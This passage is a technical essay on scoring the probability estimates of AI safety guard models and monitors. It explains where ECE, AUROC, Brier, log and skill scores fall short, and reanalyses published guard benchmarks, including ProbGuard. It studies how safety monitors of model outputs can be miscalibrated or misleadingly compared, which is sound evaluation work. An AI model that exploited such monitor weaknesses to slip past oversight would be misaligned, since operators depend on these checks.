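The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator puts the probabilities into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. In the example above, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12.

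ECE doesn't measure resolution, so an estimator like A can have a perfect ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out. Meteorologists had long known this. Bröcker (2008) remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that well-calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

Errors in opposite directions also cancel inside a bin. With fifteen equal-width bins, a common choice, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 6.7%. Suppose an estimator assigns a 1% probability of being unsafe to 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are unsafe, and a 5% probability to another 1,000, of which 1% are unsafe. The average estimate and the observed frequency in the bin are both 3%, so the ECE is zero even though the estimator rates the safer group as riskier. When unsafe outputs are rare, most cases may fall into this bin.

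More bins would expose that error, but they can also change which model looks best, as *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data* (2023) warns. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows with two cases that ECE is unstable without bins. If a safe response and an unsafe one both get a 50% probability of being unsafe, the ECE is zero. If the safe response gets 49.9% and the unsafe one 50.1%, the ECE jumps to 0.499, while the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.250 to 0.249.

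ECE also fails the test that the proper scoring rules passed. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An estimator that states every true probability exactly gets an unbinned ECE of at least one third, because no two of its estimates are the same and each is compared with a single label of 0 or 1. An estimator that always states 50% gets only the sampling error, about 0.013 with 1,000 cases. Bins of width 0.1 reduce the exact estimator's ECE to about 0.025, still about twice that of the constant estimator. Hartline and colleagues prove that all earlier calibration measures had this fault and construct one that doesn't. But even their measure shrinks towards zero as the sample grows for an estimator that always states the base rate, because it measures only calibration.

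The honest estimator is perfectly calibrated, so the 0.025 is all noise. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) found in simulations that this bias is larger for better-calibrated models. Small differences in ECE between two good estimators are therefore hard to trust.

Many studies of yes-or-no verdicts compute ECE on the guard's confidence in whichever verdict it chose, so a 10% probability of "unsafe" counts as 90% confidence in "safe". This can hide errors in the estimated risk. Suppose a guard gives a 10% probability of "unsafe" to 100 responses that are all safe, and 90% to another 100, of which 80 are unsafe. It overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups and predicts 100 unsafe responses when there are 80. But its confidence is always 90% and 180 of its 200 verdicts are right, so its ECE on confidence is zero. The Brier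 score is 0.09 whether it is computed on the probability of "unsafe" or on confidence in the verdict.

### What AUROC misses

AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. In the example with 100 outputs it is 0.825. Now divide every probability by a thousand:

| Measure | Original probabilities | Divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.138 | 0.200 |
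| Log score | 0.448 | 1.509 |
| Expected number of unsafe outputs (actual: 20) | 32 | 0.032 |

An operator who used the divided probabilities to plan human review would expect about one unsafe output in 3,000, when the real rate is one in five. AUROC does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. The same is true of the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which many guard studies report instead.

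Measures based on verdicts have a different weakness because they combine the estimator's ability with the choice of threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranks 14 guards on 79,331 texts, mainly by recall, and doesn't score their probabilities. The top-ranked guard, Qwen Guard, has a third label, "controversial". With the same outputs, it catches 84% of unsafe texts if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 47% if it counts as safe, which would move it from first place to tenth. Recall also can't show whether the 20-billion-parameter guard that missed 75% of the unsafe texts ranks texts badly or just needs a lower threshold.

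### Confident mistakes in guard models

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published an early, broad study of calibration in nine guards across twelve datasets. The guards were mostly overconfident. On one test set, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidences between 90% and 100%. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On prompts written to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had a high F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

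The study evaluated the probabilities only with ECE, and one of its results shows why that is risky. Liu and colleagues tried a correction that gives the guard a single space as input and treats the resulting probabilities as bias to remove. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every other input. This cut the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, because a guard that rates every input nearly 100% likely to be unsafe has an almost perfect ECE when every input is unsafe. On an OpenAI moderation dataset with both harmful and harmless prompts, the correction raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

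A fuller comparison was available by September 2026. Lek and colleagues, whose guard compares how likely a text is under each label, report ECE, Brier score and log score for 13 guards, averaged over seven test sets. The table shows seven of these guards. The AUPRC averages leave out one test set that has no unsafe cases.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUPRC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
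| LLaDA-Guard 8B (their own) | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best ECE, Brier score and log score of all 13 guards, but the measures rank the others differently. Qwen3Guard 8B has a worse ECE than Llama Guard 4 but a better Brier score. Both were tested on the same cases, so the uncertainty term is the same, and Qwen3Guard presumably makes up for its worse calibration with better resolution.

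The largest reversal is between Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2B. Llama Guard 4 has the better Brier score, 0.127 against 0.183, but a much worse log score, 1.69 against 0.64. An estimator that always stated 50% would have a log score of 0.69, which is also much better than Llama Guard 4's.

Very confident mistakes can give one guard a better Brier score but a worse log score than another. The Brier penalty for one case can't exceed 1, so the penalty for being wrong with 99.9999% confidence is only a little higher than the penalty for being wrong with 90% confidence, which is 0.81. Under the log score, the penalties for the same two mistakes are 13.8 and 2.3. Suppose a guard is right with near certainty on 88 cases out of 100 and gives the correct label a probability of one in a million on the other 12. Its Brier score is 0.12 and its log score is 1.66. A guard that is always 75% confident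 and is right on 80 of the 100 cases has a worse Brier score, 0.16, but a much better log score, 0.51.

Llama Guard 4's numbers are close to those of the first imaginary guard. If its Brier score came almost entirely from mistakes made with near certainty, about 13% of its verdicts would be such mistakes, and for a typical mistake it would have given the correct label a probability of roughly two in a million. The published averages are not enough to confirm this, and a single test set could account for much of the log score.

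ShieldGemma 2B still has a lower average F1 score than Llama Guard 4 at a threshold of 0.5 (35% against 76%), and its AUPRC is lower too. Llama Guard 4 is therefore the better choice for an operator who blocks at 0.5. But its raw probabilities are unsuitable for an operator who lets responses through without review whenever the predicted risk is below one in 10,000, because those responses may include many of the unsafe ones.

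### General models against guards on the same items

Lek and colleagues compared guards only with other guards. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on the same items. It used about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. The general-purpose models are small open ones from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

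All six general models were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. Their log scores ranged from 0.73 to 2.44, so each did worse than it would have by always stating 50%.

Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B also made opposite kinds of mistakes. Llama flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo had the lowest log score of the six models, so a developer choosing by log score would have picked the model that missed the most harmful content. Its ECE of 0.127 was also close to the lowest, Qwen2.5 32B's 0.126. Computing ECE separately for harmful and benign items reveals this kind of imbalance. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones.

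For the comparison with guards, Hu left out a benchmark on everyday morality, which the guards' policies don't cover.

| System | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (mean of six) | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

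All four guards raised fewer false alarms and had a lower ECE than the average general model. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma did so partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis did well on both kinds of error, although each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

Hu also compared two ways of getting a confidence score from the general models. For all six models, the score that the model wrote down, from 1 to 10, had a lower ECE than its token probabilities, but the token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The token probabilities are therefore the better choice for an operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a reviewer, despite their worse ECE.

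### What temperature scaling can repair

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The developer converts each probability p into log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the value of T that gives the best log score on a set of labelled cases, then applies it to new ones. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. This T is unrelated to a model's sampling temperature.

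Hu fitted one T for each general model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Mistral 7B, a T of 5.7 reduced ECE from 0.198 to 0.035. That T changes a stated probability of 99.9% to 77% and one of 90% to 60%.

Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order (99.9% still ranks above 90%), so AUROC doesn't change. It therefore can't help a model whose confidence poorly predicts its mistakes. When Hu set aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 14% to 4% for Qwen2.5 32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo, both before and after scaling.

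Temperature scaling also leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so verdicts at that threshold don't change. Llama 3.1 8B still flags 85% of benign items after scaling, and its ECE remains at 0.118. Correcting a lean towards one verdict requires adding a constant to the log odds as well as dividing them, as logistic regression does. Temperature scaling does change decisions at other thresholds. With a T of 5.7, an operator who flags everything above 10% will flag every output whose original probability was above about four in a million.

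Temperature scaling might also remove most of Llama Guard 4's excess log score, if the cause is extreme confidence. With a T of 5, a probability of two in a million for the correct label becomes 7%, and the penalty drops from 13.1 to 2.7. However, the developer needs labelled cases that resemble the operator's traffic to choose T. Liu and colleagues had to fit T on one small dataset and apply it to all the others. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

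## What does a skill score add, and which baseline should it use?

A Brier score of 0.040 looks better than one of 0.15, but the lower score may only mean that the test set was easier. Mason (2008) points out that forecasters who know an event is rare will learn to give it a probability near zero most of the time, and will easily get a low Brier score that way. A skill score allows for this by comparing the estimator with a baseline, which is a simple reference estimator scored on the same cases:

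skill = 1 − (estimator's score) / (baseline's score)

An estimator's skill is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it scores the same as the baseline, and negative if it scores worse than the baseline. Using Brier scores in the formula gives the Brier skill score, and using log scores gives the log skill score.

Skill scores come from weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are much harder to forecast than others. A forecaster in a changeable climate may do better work than one in a stable climate and still get a worse raw score. The usual baseline is climatology, the long-run frequency of the event. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, where the baseline could be a smoothed version of the local historical record for that date. Wheatcroft reports in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) that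 skill scores are still headline measures at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK's Met Office.

### One comparison, two answers

Suppose an evaluator has results from two test sets. For each set, the baseline always predicts the base rate ō, so its Brier score is ō(1 − ō).

| | Set with 5% unsafe | Set with 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's Brier score | 0.040 | 0.15 |
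| Baseline's Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Brier skill score | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The result on the first set is better by the raw score, and the result on the second set is better by the skill score. Murphy's split of the Brier score explains why. The baseline's score is the uncertainty term, so

skill = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty

On the first set, the estimator reduced the error by 0.0075, compared with 0.0475 for a perfect estimator. On the second, it reduced the error by 0.10, compared with 0.25.

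This doesn't prove that the estimator with a skill of 0.40 is better. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same cases. Dividing by the baseline's score adjusts for the difference in base rate, but the unsafe outputs in one set may also be more blatant than those in the other. If both estimators run on the same set, the divisor is the same, so the skill score ranks them exactly as the raw score does. In that case, the skill score adds a zero point, the baseline's performance, without which a reader who sees only "0.040" can't tell whether the estimator is useful.

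The log skill score works the same way. The baseline's log score is −ō ln ō − (1 − ō) ln(1 − ō), which is 0.199 for a base rate of 5% and 0.693 for 50%. The estimator in the earlier example with 100 outputs had a log score of 0.448 against a baseline of 0.500, so its log skill is 0.10. Its Brier skill is 0.14. Recalibration would raise the log skill to 0.27 and the Brier skill to 0.29.

A skill of 1 is often impossible. Suppose half of all prompts have a 5% risk of an unsafe response and the other half have a 35% risk. An estimator that states these probabilities exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.1375. A baseline that always predicts the 20% base rate scores 0.16, so the best possible estimator has a skill of 0.14. A higher expected skill would require predicting the random choices that the model makes while writing. Wheatcroft makes this objection about weather, where measurement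 errors rule out perfect forecasts, and argues that a skill score therefore gives a false impression of how much forecasts can still improve.

### What beating each baseline proves

A skill score depends on its baseline as much as on the estimator. The table compares the estimator that scored 0.040 on the set with 5% unsafe outputs with seven baselines. The scores of the cheap classifier and the earlier model are invented, as are the category rates explained below.

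| Baseline | Its Brier score | Estimator's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Earlier version of the model | 0.060 | 0.33 |
| Always 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Base rate known beforehand (2%) | 0.0484 | 0.17 |
| Base rate of the test set (5%) | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Cheap classifier | 0.042 | 0.05 |
| Base rate of each harm category | 0.0394 | −0.02 |

Beating a baseline of "always 0.5" shows very little when unsafe outputs are rare. An estimator that always gave a probability of zero would have a skill score of 0.80 against that baseline. The comparison is still worth a quick check with the log score, because Llama Guard 4 and all six of Hu's general-purpose models fail to beat the baseline.

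The "always 0" baseline is equivalent to having no estimator and letting every output through. An estimator that can't beat its Brier score is, by that measure, no better than assuming every output is safe. The baseline's Brier score equals the base rate ō, which is slightly higher than ō(1 − ō) and nearly identical to it when unsafe outputs are rare. The baseline is useless for the log score because a single unsafe output makes its average infinite.

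The base rate of the test set is harder to beat because it uses the share of unsafe labels in the set, which no estimator has in advance. Under any proper scoring rule, it is also the constant estimate with the lowest average penalty on that set. The best constant can differ from the base rate only under improper measures such as absolute error. An estimator that beats the best constant must have some ability to tell the cases apart.

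A base rate known beforehand, such as last month's, is a fairer baseline because an operator could have used it. But if that rate is inaccurate, the baseline is easy to beat. If last month's rate was 20%, the baseline scores 0.07 and the same estimator's skill rises to 0.43. The estimator may then beat the baseline only because its probabilities reflect that unsafe outputs have become less common.

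A baseline that uses the unsafe rate of each harm category is a much stronger test. Suppose 32 of the 100 responses about weapons are unsafe, as are 18 of the other 900 responses in the set. A baseline that assigns 32% to every response about weapons and 2% to every other response scores 0.0394, slightly better than the estimator. So the estimator's skill of 0.16 against the overall base rate could come entirely from recognising the topic. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, raise the same concern about weather forecasts pooled from places with different climates.

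Comparing a large guard model with a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression on the words of the response, shows whether the guard model is worth its extra compute. In *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models*, Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2019) made a similar comparison for forecasts of whether the next day's temperature in Hannover, relative to the seasonal norm, would rise above a threshold. One method was a physical model of the global atmosphere, run fifteen times from slightly different starting points. The other was a formula that multiplied the current day's deviation from the norm by 0.72 and allowed for random error. At some low thresholds, the atmospheric model was barely better than the base rate, and the formula was clearly better than the atmospheric model. After the researchers corrected the atmospheric model for its systematic errors, it was better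 than the formula at every threshold, by up to 0.3 in skill. An evaluator who compares a guard model with a classifier fitted to local data should therefore recalibrate the guard model first, or the comparison will mostly measure calibration.

Other kinds of estimator need other simple baselines. When a model predicts its own behaviour, one baseline is the same model's prediction about capable agents in general. For very rare outputs, the baseline is plain sampling with the same amount of compute.

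The most natural baseline for developers is an earlier version of the model. Comparing against it shows whether the model has improved, but not whether either version is useful. In the table, the earlier version scored 0.060, so a new version that scored 0.050 would have a skill of 0.17 against it, but both would still be worse than always stating 5%.

If an evaluation has room for only one baseline, it should probably use the base rates of the harm categories, taken from earlier data. An operator could use these rates in practice, they are hard enough to beat that doing so shows some skill, and fixing them in advance avoids a problem with hedging described below. The next baseline to add is a classifier that needs little compute. Whichever baseline is used, the evaluator should publish the raw scores of both the estimator and the baseline so that readers can substitute another.

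### Mason's objection to the base rate

Simon Mason argued in 2004 that the base rate is too strict a definition of "no skill". Suppose an estimator gives 0% or 10% at random on the set with 5% unsafe outputs. Its estimates are no more informative than a constant 5%, yet its expected Brier score is 0.050 and its skill is −0.05. Informative estimators can also have negative skill. Estimator B from the table of ten responses ranks them perfectly but has a skill of −1.57.

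Mason proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts themselves, chosen so that unskilled forecasts never have a negative expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, reply that a positive score then no longer implies skill. They also prove that a scoring rule that averages a penalty over separate cases can't be both equitable and strictly proper. A rule is "equitable" if all constant forecasts get the same expected score, on the grounds that they are all equally uninformed. But if 5% of outputs are unsafe, a strictly proper rule must give a constant forecast of 5% a better expected score than any other constant.

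A baseline that randomly shuffles the estimator's own probabilities among the cases illustrates the conflict, though it is not Mason's formula. Every constant forecast has a skill of 0 against its shuffled version, as equitability requires, and estimator B's skill rises from −1.57 to 0.14. For the prompts with risks of 5% and 35%, an honest estimator has a skill of 0.25 against its shuffled probabilities, while one that exaggerates and states 0% and 40% has a skill of 0.30. Against the base rate, the honest estimator has the higher skill, 0.14 compared with 0.125.

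Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety the more important property, and that seems right for a safety estimator. An operator who adds up probabilities or compares them with a threshold needs undistorted probabilities, and can accept a scale on which some uninformed estimators score below zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring an estimator to beat the best score that any unskilled forecast could get. Mason's point still matters for interpreting results. Negative skill means that the probabilities are worse than a constant as they stand, but recalibration may fix this.

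### Why dividing by a baseline can reward hedging

Skill scores are generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, because the baseline's score may depend on the outcomes. An error then counts for more when the outcomes make the baseline's score small, so an estimator can improve its skill score by shifting its probabilities towards what is likely in those cases.

The effect is largest when the evaluator divides the estimator's penalty by the baseline's separately for each response. Suppose the baseline estimate is always 5% and a response has a true risk of 10%. If the response turns out safe, the baseline's penalty is 0.0025, so dividing by it multiplies the estimator's penalty by 400. If the response turns out unsafe, the baseline's penalty is 0.9025, so dividing by it changes almost nothing. The estimator's expected skill is therefore highest when its estimate is about 0.03% instead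 of 10%.

Dividing once, after averaging over the whole set, is much safer. In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, another 1973 paper, Murphy compared a skill score defined on individual forecasts with one defined on a collection. Both were improper. The individual version could encourage considerable hedging, while the collective version generally encouraged only a little, and less as the collection grew. Murphy judged the collective version approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more forecasts.

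To see how fast the effect fades, suppose each response has an independent 10% risk of being unsafe, the estimator has no information beyond that risk, and the baseline is the test set's base rate. The table gives the constant probability with the best expected skill.

| Responses in the set | Best probability to state | Gain in expected skill over stating 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.010 |
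| 100 | 9.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 0.000007 |

With 100 responses, the baseline's score is smallest when few of them are unsafe. Dividing by it therefore gives errors the most weight in those samples, and the estimator can raise its expected skill by stating less than 10%. With only 10 responses, about a third of sets also contain no unsafe response, which makes the baseline's score zero and the skill undefined. If the evaluator discards those sets, the remaining ones have more unsafe responses than average, and overstating the risk raises expected skill. In a large set the observed base rate hardly varies, so the baseline's score is almost constant, and dividing a proper score by a constant leaves it proper.

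The danger arises when an evaluator averages skill scores over many small sets, for example ten responses for each of fifty kinds of harm, and then uses that average to choose or tune a guard. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that taking the base rate from other data avoids this, because the baseline's expected score ō(1 − ō) is then a fixed number and the skill score stays proper. An evaluator can also average the raw scores over all the sets and then divide once.

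### When the baseline's score is close to zero

When unsafe outputs are rare, a single false alarm can greatly change the skill score, which is a worse problem than hedging. Suppose one of 1,000 responses is unsafe, so the baseline's Brier score is 0.000999. An estimator that gives the unsafe response 50% and every other response 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.000251 and a skill of 0.75. If it also gave one of the safe responses 90%, its skill would fall to −0.06, which is worse than predicting a constant. If 500 of the 1,000 responses were unsafe, the same false alarm would lower the skill by 0.003.

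One response can change the total squared error by at most 1, so it can change the skill by at most 1/(n·ō(1 − ō)), where n is the number of responses and ō is the fraction that are unsafe. When unsafe outputs are rare, this is roughly one divided by the number of unsafe outputs. With five unsafe responses, the skill score is about as sensitive to a single response in a test set of a million as in a test set of a thousand. Siegert and colleagues had this problem with extreme temperatures. At very high and very low thresholds, the confidence intervals around the skill scores became so wide that the methods no longer differed significantly.

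Dividing by the baseline's score also biases the skill score. Wheatcroft calculates the average skill score in a simple case where two equally good forecasters make normally distributed errors. The true skill of one relative to the other is zero, but the average score is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts, or −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. The average is negative because a skill score can't exceed 1 but can fall far below zero when the baseline happens to do well. In Wheatcroft's simulations, the Brier and log skill scores were also biased, but the difference between two raw scores was not. An evaluator who tests for significance with skill scores will therefore find the baseline superior too often.

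### PredictaBoard and FutureSim

Two recent benchmarks handle the baseline differently. Both score probabilities that come from language models or are about them, though neither benchmark is about unsafe outputs.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests "assessors", small classifiers that read a question and estimate the probability that a given language model will answer it correctly. It combines 41 language models with 12 kinds of assessor. Raw Brier scores aren't comparable across the language models because the models differ in accuracy. An assessor that always states a model's accuracy q scores q(1 − q), so it gets a good score if the model is nearly always wrong. An estimator of unsafe outputs would get a good score in the same way if the model refused every request.

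Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use a score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. For each case, it subtracts the assessor's Brier penalty from the baseline's, then divides the difference by c² if the assessor's probability is at or below the average c, and by (1 − c)² if it is above. An assessor that always gives c scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, as with the Brier skill score. The divisor depends on the assessor's probability but not on the outcome, so the score stays proper if c is fixed in advance. However, it weights cases unevenly. With a base rate of 5%, correctly giving a response a 1% risk has an expected score of 0.64, compared with 0.22 for correctly giving one a 50% risk.

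Most assessors were slightly better or slightly worse than the constant prediction. The best reached a skill score of about 0.15, and no assessor scored above zero for models with low accuracy. Results were even worse, especially in calibration, on a benchmark the assessors had not been trained on. Raw Brier scores alone would not have shown how little most assessors added.

In *FutureSim* (2026), Goel, Chandak and colleagues had AI agents forecast 330 world events from the first three months of 2026 while reading the news day by day. The questions are open-ended, such as who will win an election, so there is no base rate to use as a baseline. The agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. Its score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over those answers and the true one. An agent scores 0 for abstaining, 1 for certainty in the right answer, and −1 for certainty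 in a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues call this a Brier skill score and prove that it is proper. In the usual skill score formula, the baseline is an agent that always abstains, which has a penalty of 1 on every question.

If an agent names one answer, gives it probability q and has a chance p of being right, its expected score is 2pq − q². This is negative whenever q is more than twice p. An agent that is right a quarter of the time averages 0.06 if it states 25% and −0.14 if it states 70%. GPT 5.5, which was right on 25% of the questions, scored best. The open-weight models ended below zero when run in the software their developers recommend, so they would have scored higher by not answering. With software that Goel and colleagues built for the task, the models that started below zero finished above it.

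Abstaining is a sensible baseline for questions with countless possible answers, but it would be far too easy to beat for a yes-or-no event. On a set with 5% unsafe outputs, the *FutureSim* formula would give 0.90 to an estimator that called every output safe, 0.905 to one that always stated 5%, and 0.92 to the estimator with a Brier score of 0.040.

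## Why is a relative improvement not enough?

Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard, their estimator for partial responses, has an average Brier score 79.6% lower than that of the best of 13 competitors. By the skill formula, this is a skill of 0.796 with that competitor as the baseline. The percentage depends as much on the competitor's errors as on ProbGuard's accuracy, so an operator can't tell from it whether ProbGuard's probabilities are good enough to act on.

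### ProbGuard and its test

ProbGuard uses more than the words written so far to estimate the chance that a partial response will end up unsafe. At each step, it takes the model's 50 most probable next tokens and averages their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model), weighted by probability. For example, if a model was equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry" and happened to write "Sorry", ProbGuard receives a mixture of both.

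ProbGuard's training targets are Monte Carlo targets, each from sixteen continuations of a partial response. The judge is CalibEval, a classifier that Huang and colleagues trained because commercial moderation services would have been slow and expensive. They then train ProbGuard, which starts from the language model Qwen3 8B, to minimize the log score with the target t in place of a label:

−[ t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q) ]

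This formula is linear in t, so random errors in the targets cancel on average, and the expected penalty is still lowest when the estimate q equals the true risk. Using sixteen samples is therefore less of a problem for training than for testing.

Huang and colleagues test three models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) on 1,000 prompts from each of three collections (PKU, WildGuard and S-Eval). For each of the nine combinations of model and collection, they compare estimates made after ten tokens with targets based on sixteen samples. The competing methods are six guard models, two monitors that check text as the model writes it, three classifiers that read the model's activations, and two methods that prompt the model itself. Qwen3Guard-Stream, one of the monitors, has the best average score of these competing methods.

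| Setting | ProbGuard's Brier score | Qwen3Guard-Stream's Brier score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 0.029 | 0.142 | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2, PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 57% |
| Qwen3, PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 88% |
| Llama 3, S-Eval | 0.0690 | 0.3162 | 78% |

A larger reduction doesn't mean a better score. ProbGuard's best score in the table comes with the smallest reduction, and its score on Llama 3 with S-Eval is sixteen times as high as that despite a 78% reduction. The size of the reduction also depends on which competitor ProbGuard is compared with. Against ShieldHead, which scores 0.134 on Llama 3 with S-Eval, the reduction would be 48%. ShieldHead also has a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in that setting (0.094 against 0.099), although Huang and colleagues credit ProbGuard with the best calibration in all nine settings. The overall reduction is 70% when ProbGuard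 is compared with the best competitor in each setting rather than the one that is best on average.

### What the competitors were up against

None of the 13 competitors always states the same probability. An estimator that always stated 50% could not score worse than 0.25 in this test, because no target is more than 0.5 away from it. Of the competitors' 117 scores, 60 are worse than that, including two of Qwen3Guard-Stream's. A constant equal to the average target would do better still, and would match Qwen3Guard-Stream's average of 0.142 in any setting where the average risk is below 17%, and perhaps in others. Huang and colleagues don't publish the average risks, so readers can't calculate ProbGuard's skill against such a constant. The skill would be 0.71 if the constant scored 0.10 on average, and 0.42 if it scored 0.05.

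Huang and colleagues adopted their version of the Brier score from Yang and colleagues, who do include an uninformed baseline of random numbers between 0 and 1. This baseline is easy to beat, but Yang and colleagues also publish each model's average accuracy, which readers can use to construct a harder one. When they asked the model Olmo 3 7B how likely it was to answer trivia questions correctly, its replies scored 0.272, slightly better than the 0.275 for random numbers. Always answering 49%, the model's average accuracy, would have scored about 0.19.

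Most of the competitors were also designed to classify text, not to predict how it will continue. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers labelled a training response as unsafe only from the point where at least 85% of sampled continuations were unsafe or controversial and a second model, told not to predict what came next, judged the text so far to be unsafe. A harmless opening that leads to an unsafe response 95% of the time should therefore be labelled "safe". If Qwen3Guard-Stream learned this rule perfectly and gave that opening a probability of 0, its penalty in Huang and colleagues' test would be 0.90.

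ProbGuard, by contrast, was trained on the same kind of target used in the test, with different prompts from the same three collections. The same judge labelled the training and test data, so ProbGuard could also have learned CalibEval's consistent mistakes, which would improve its score.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that most of the gain comes from training on the target. They trained a version of ProbGuard on token-based input instead of the weighted mixtures and kept the targets unchanged. On the PKU prompts, this version averages 0.0167 over the three models, compared with 0.0137 for the full version and 0.106 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Relative to Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-based version achieves a reduction of 84% and the full version 87%.

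A fairer test would first recalibrate every competitor on ProbGuard's training targets, because recalibration alone can greatly change a Brier score. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B whether it could answer each question in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and used the probability of "Yes" as the estimate. Its Brier score was 0.601. Isotonic regression, which replaces each estimate with a fitted value while never reversing the order, lowered this to 0.028, a reduction of 95%. But the model answers only 3.1% of these questions correctly, so predicting 3.1% for every question would score at most 0.030. Nearly all of the improvement could have come from learning that the model is usually wrong.

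### How much of the score is sampling noise

Even an estimator that stated every true risk exactly would not score zero in this test, because its targets come from only sixteen samples. Yang and colleagues give the expected penalty when the target is the average of k samples:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/k

The second term is noise in the target. When the risk is 50%, it equals 0.0156 with sixteen samples and 0.0025 with the hundred samples that Yang and colleagues use.

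For Qwen3 on PKU prompts, sixteen-sample targets have a root mean square error of 0.0711, which estimates the average noise in ProbGuard's test. Squaring this error gives about 0.005, so roughly a third of ProbGuard's score of 0.0141 is noise that no estimator could remove. Huang and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is approximate because the 128-sample references behind the 0.0711 figure contain noise too. Subtracting the noise from the score leaves 0.009, which corresponds to a typical error of about nine percentage points.

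The same subtraction makes ProbGuard's lead larger, because the noise is a much smaller part of its rival's score. If the evaluator had used a single label for each partial response, the noise would have been sixteen times as large and the lead much smaller:

| Target, for Qwen3 on PKU | ProbGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk (estimated) | 0.009 | 0.110 | 92% |
| Sixteen samples (published) | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 88% |
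| One label (estimated) | 0.09 | 0.19 | about half |

The estimates are equally accurate in all three rows, and the difference between the two scores is always about 0.10, but the percentage reduction changes. A reduction of 88% in one paper and 50% in another may therefore differ only because the evaluations used different numbers of samples.

### Scales that don't need a competitor

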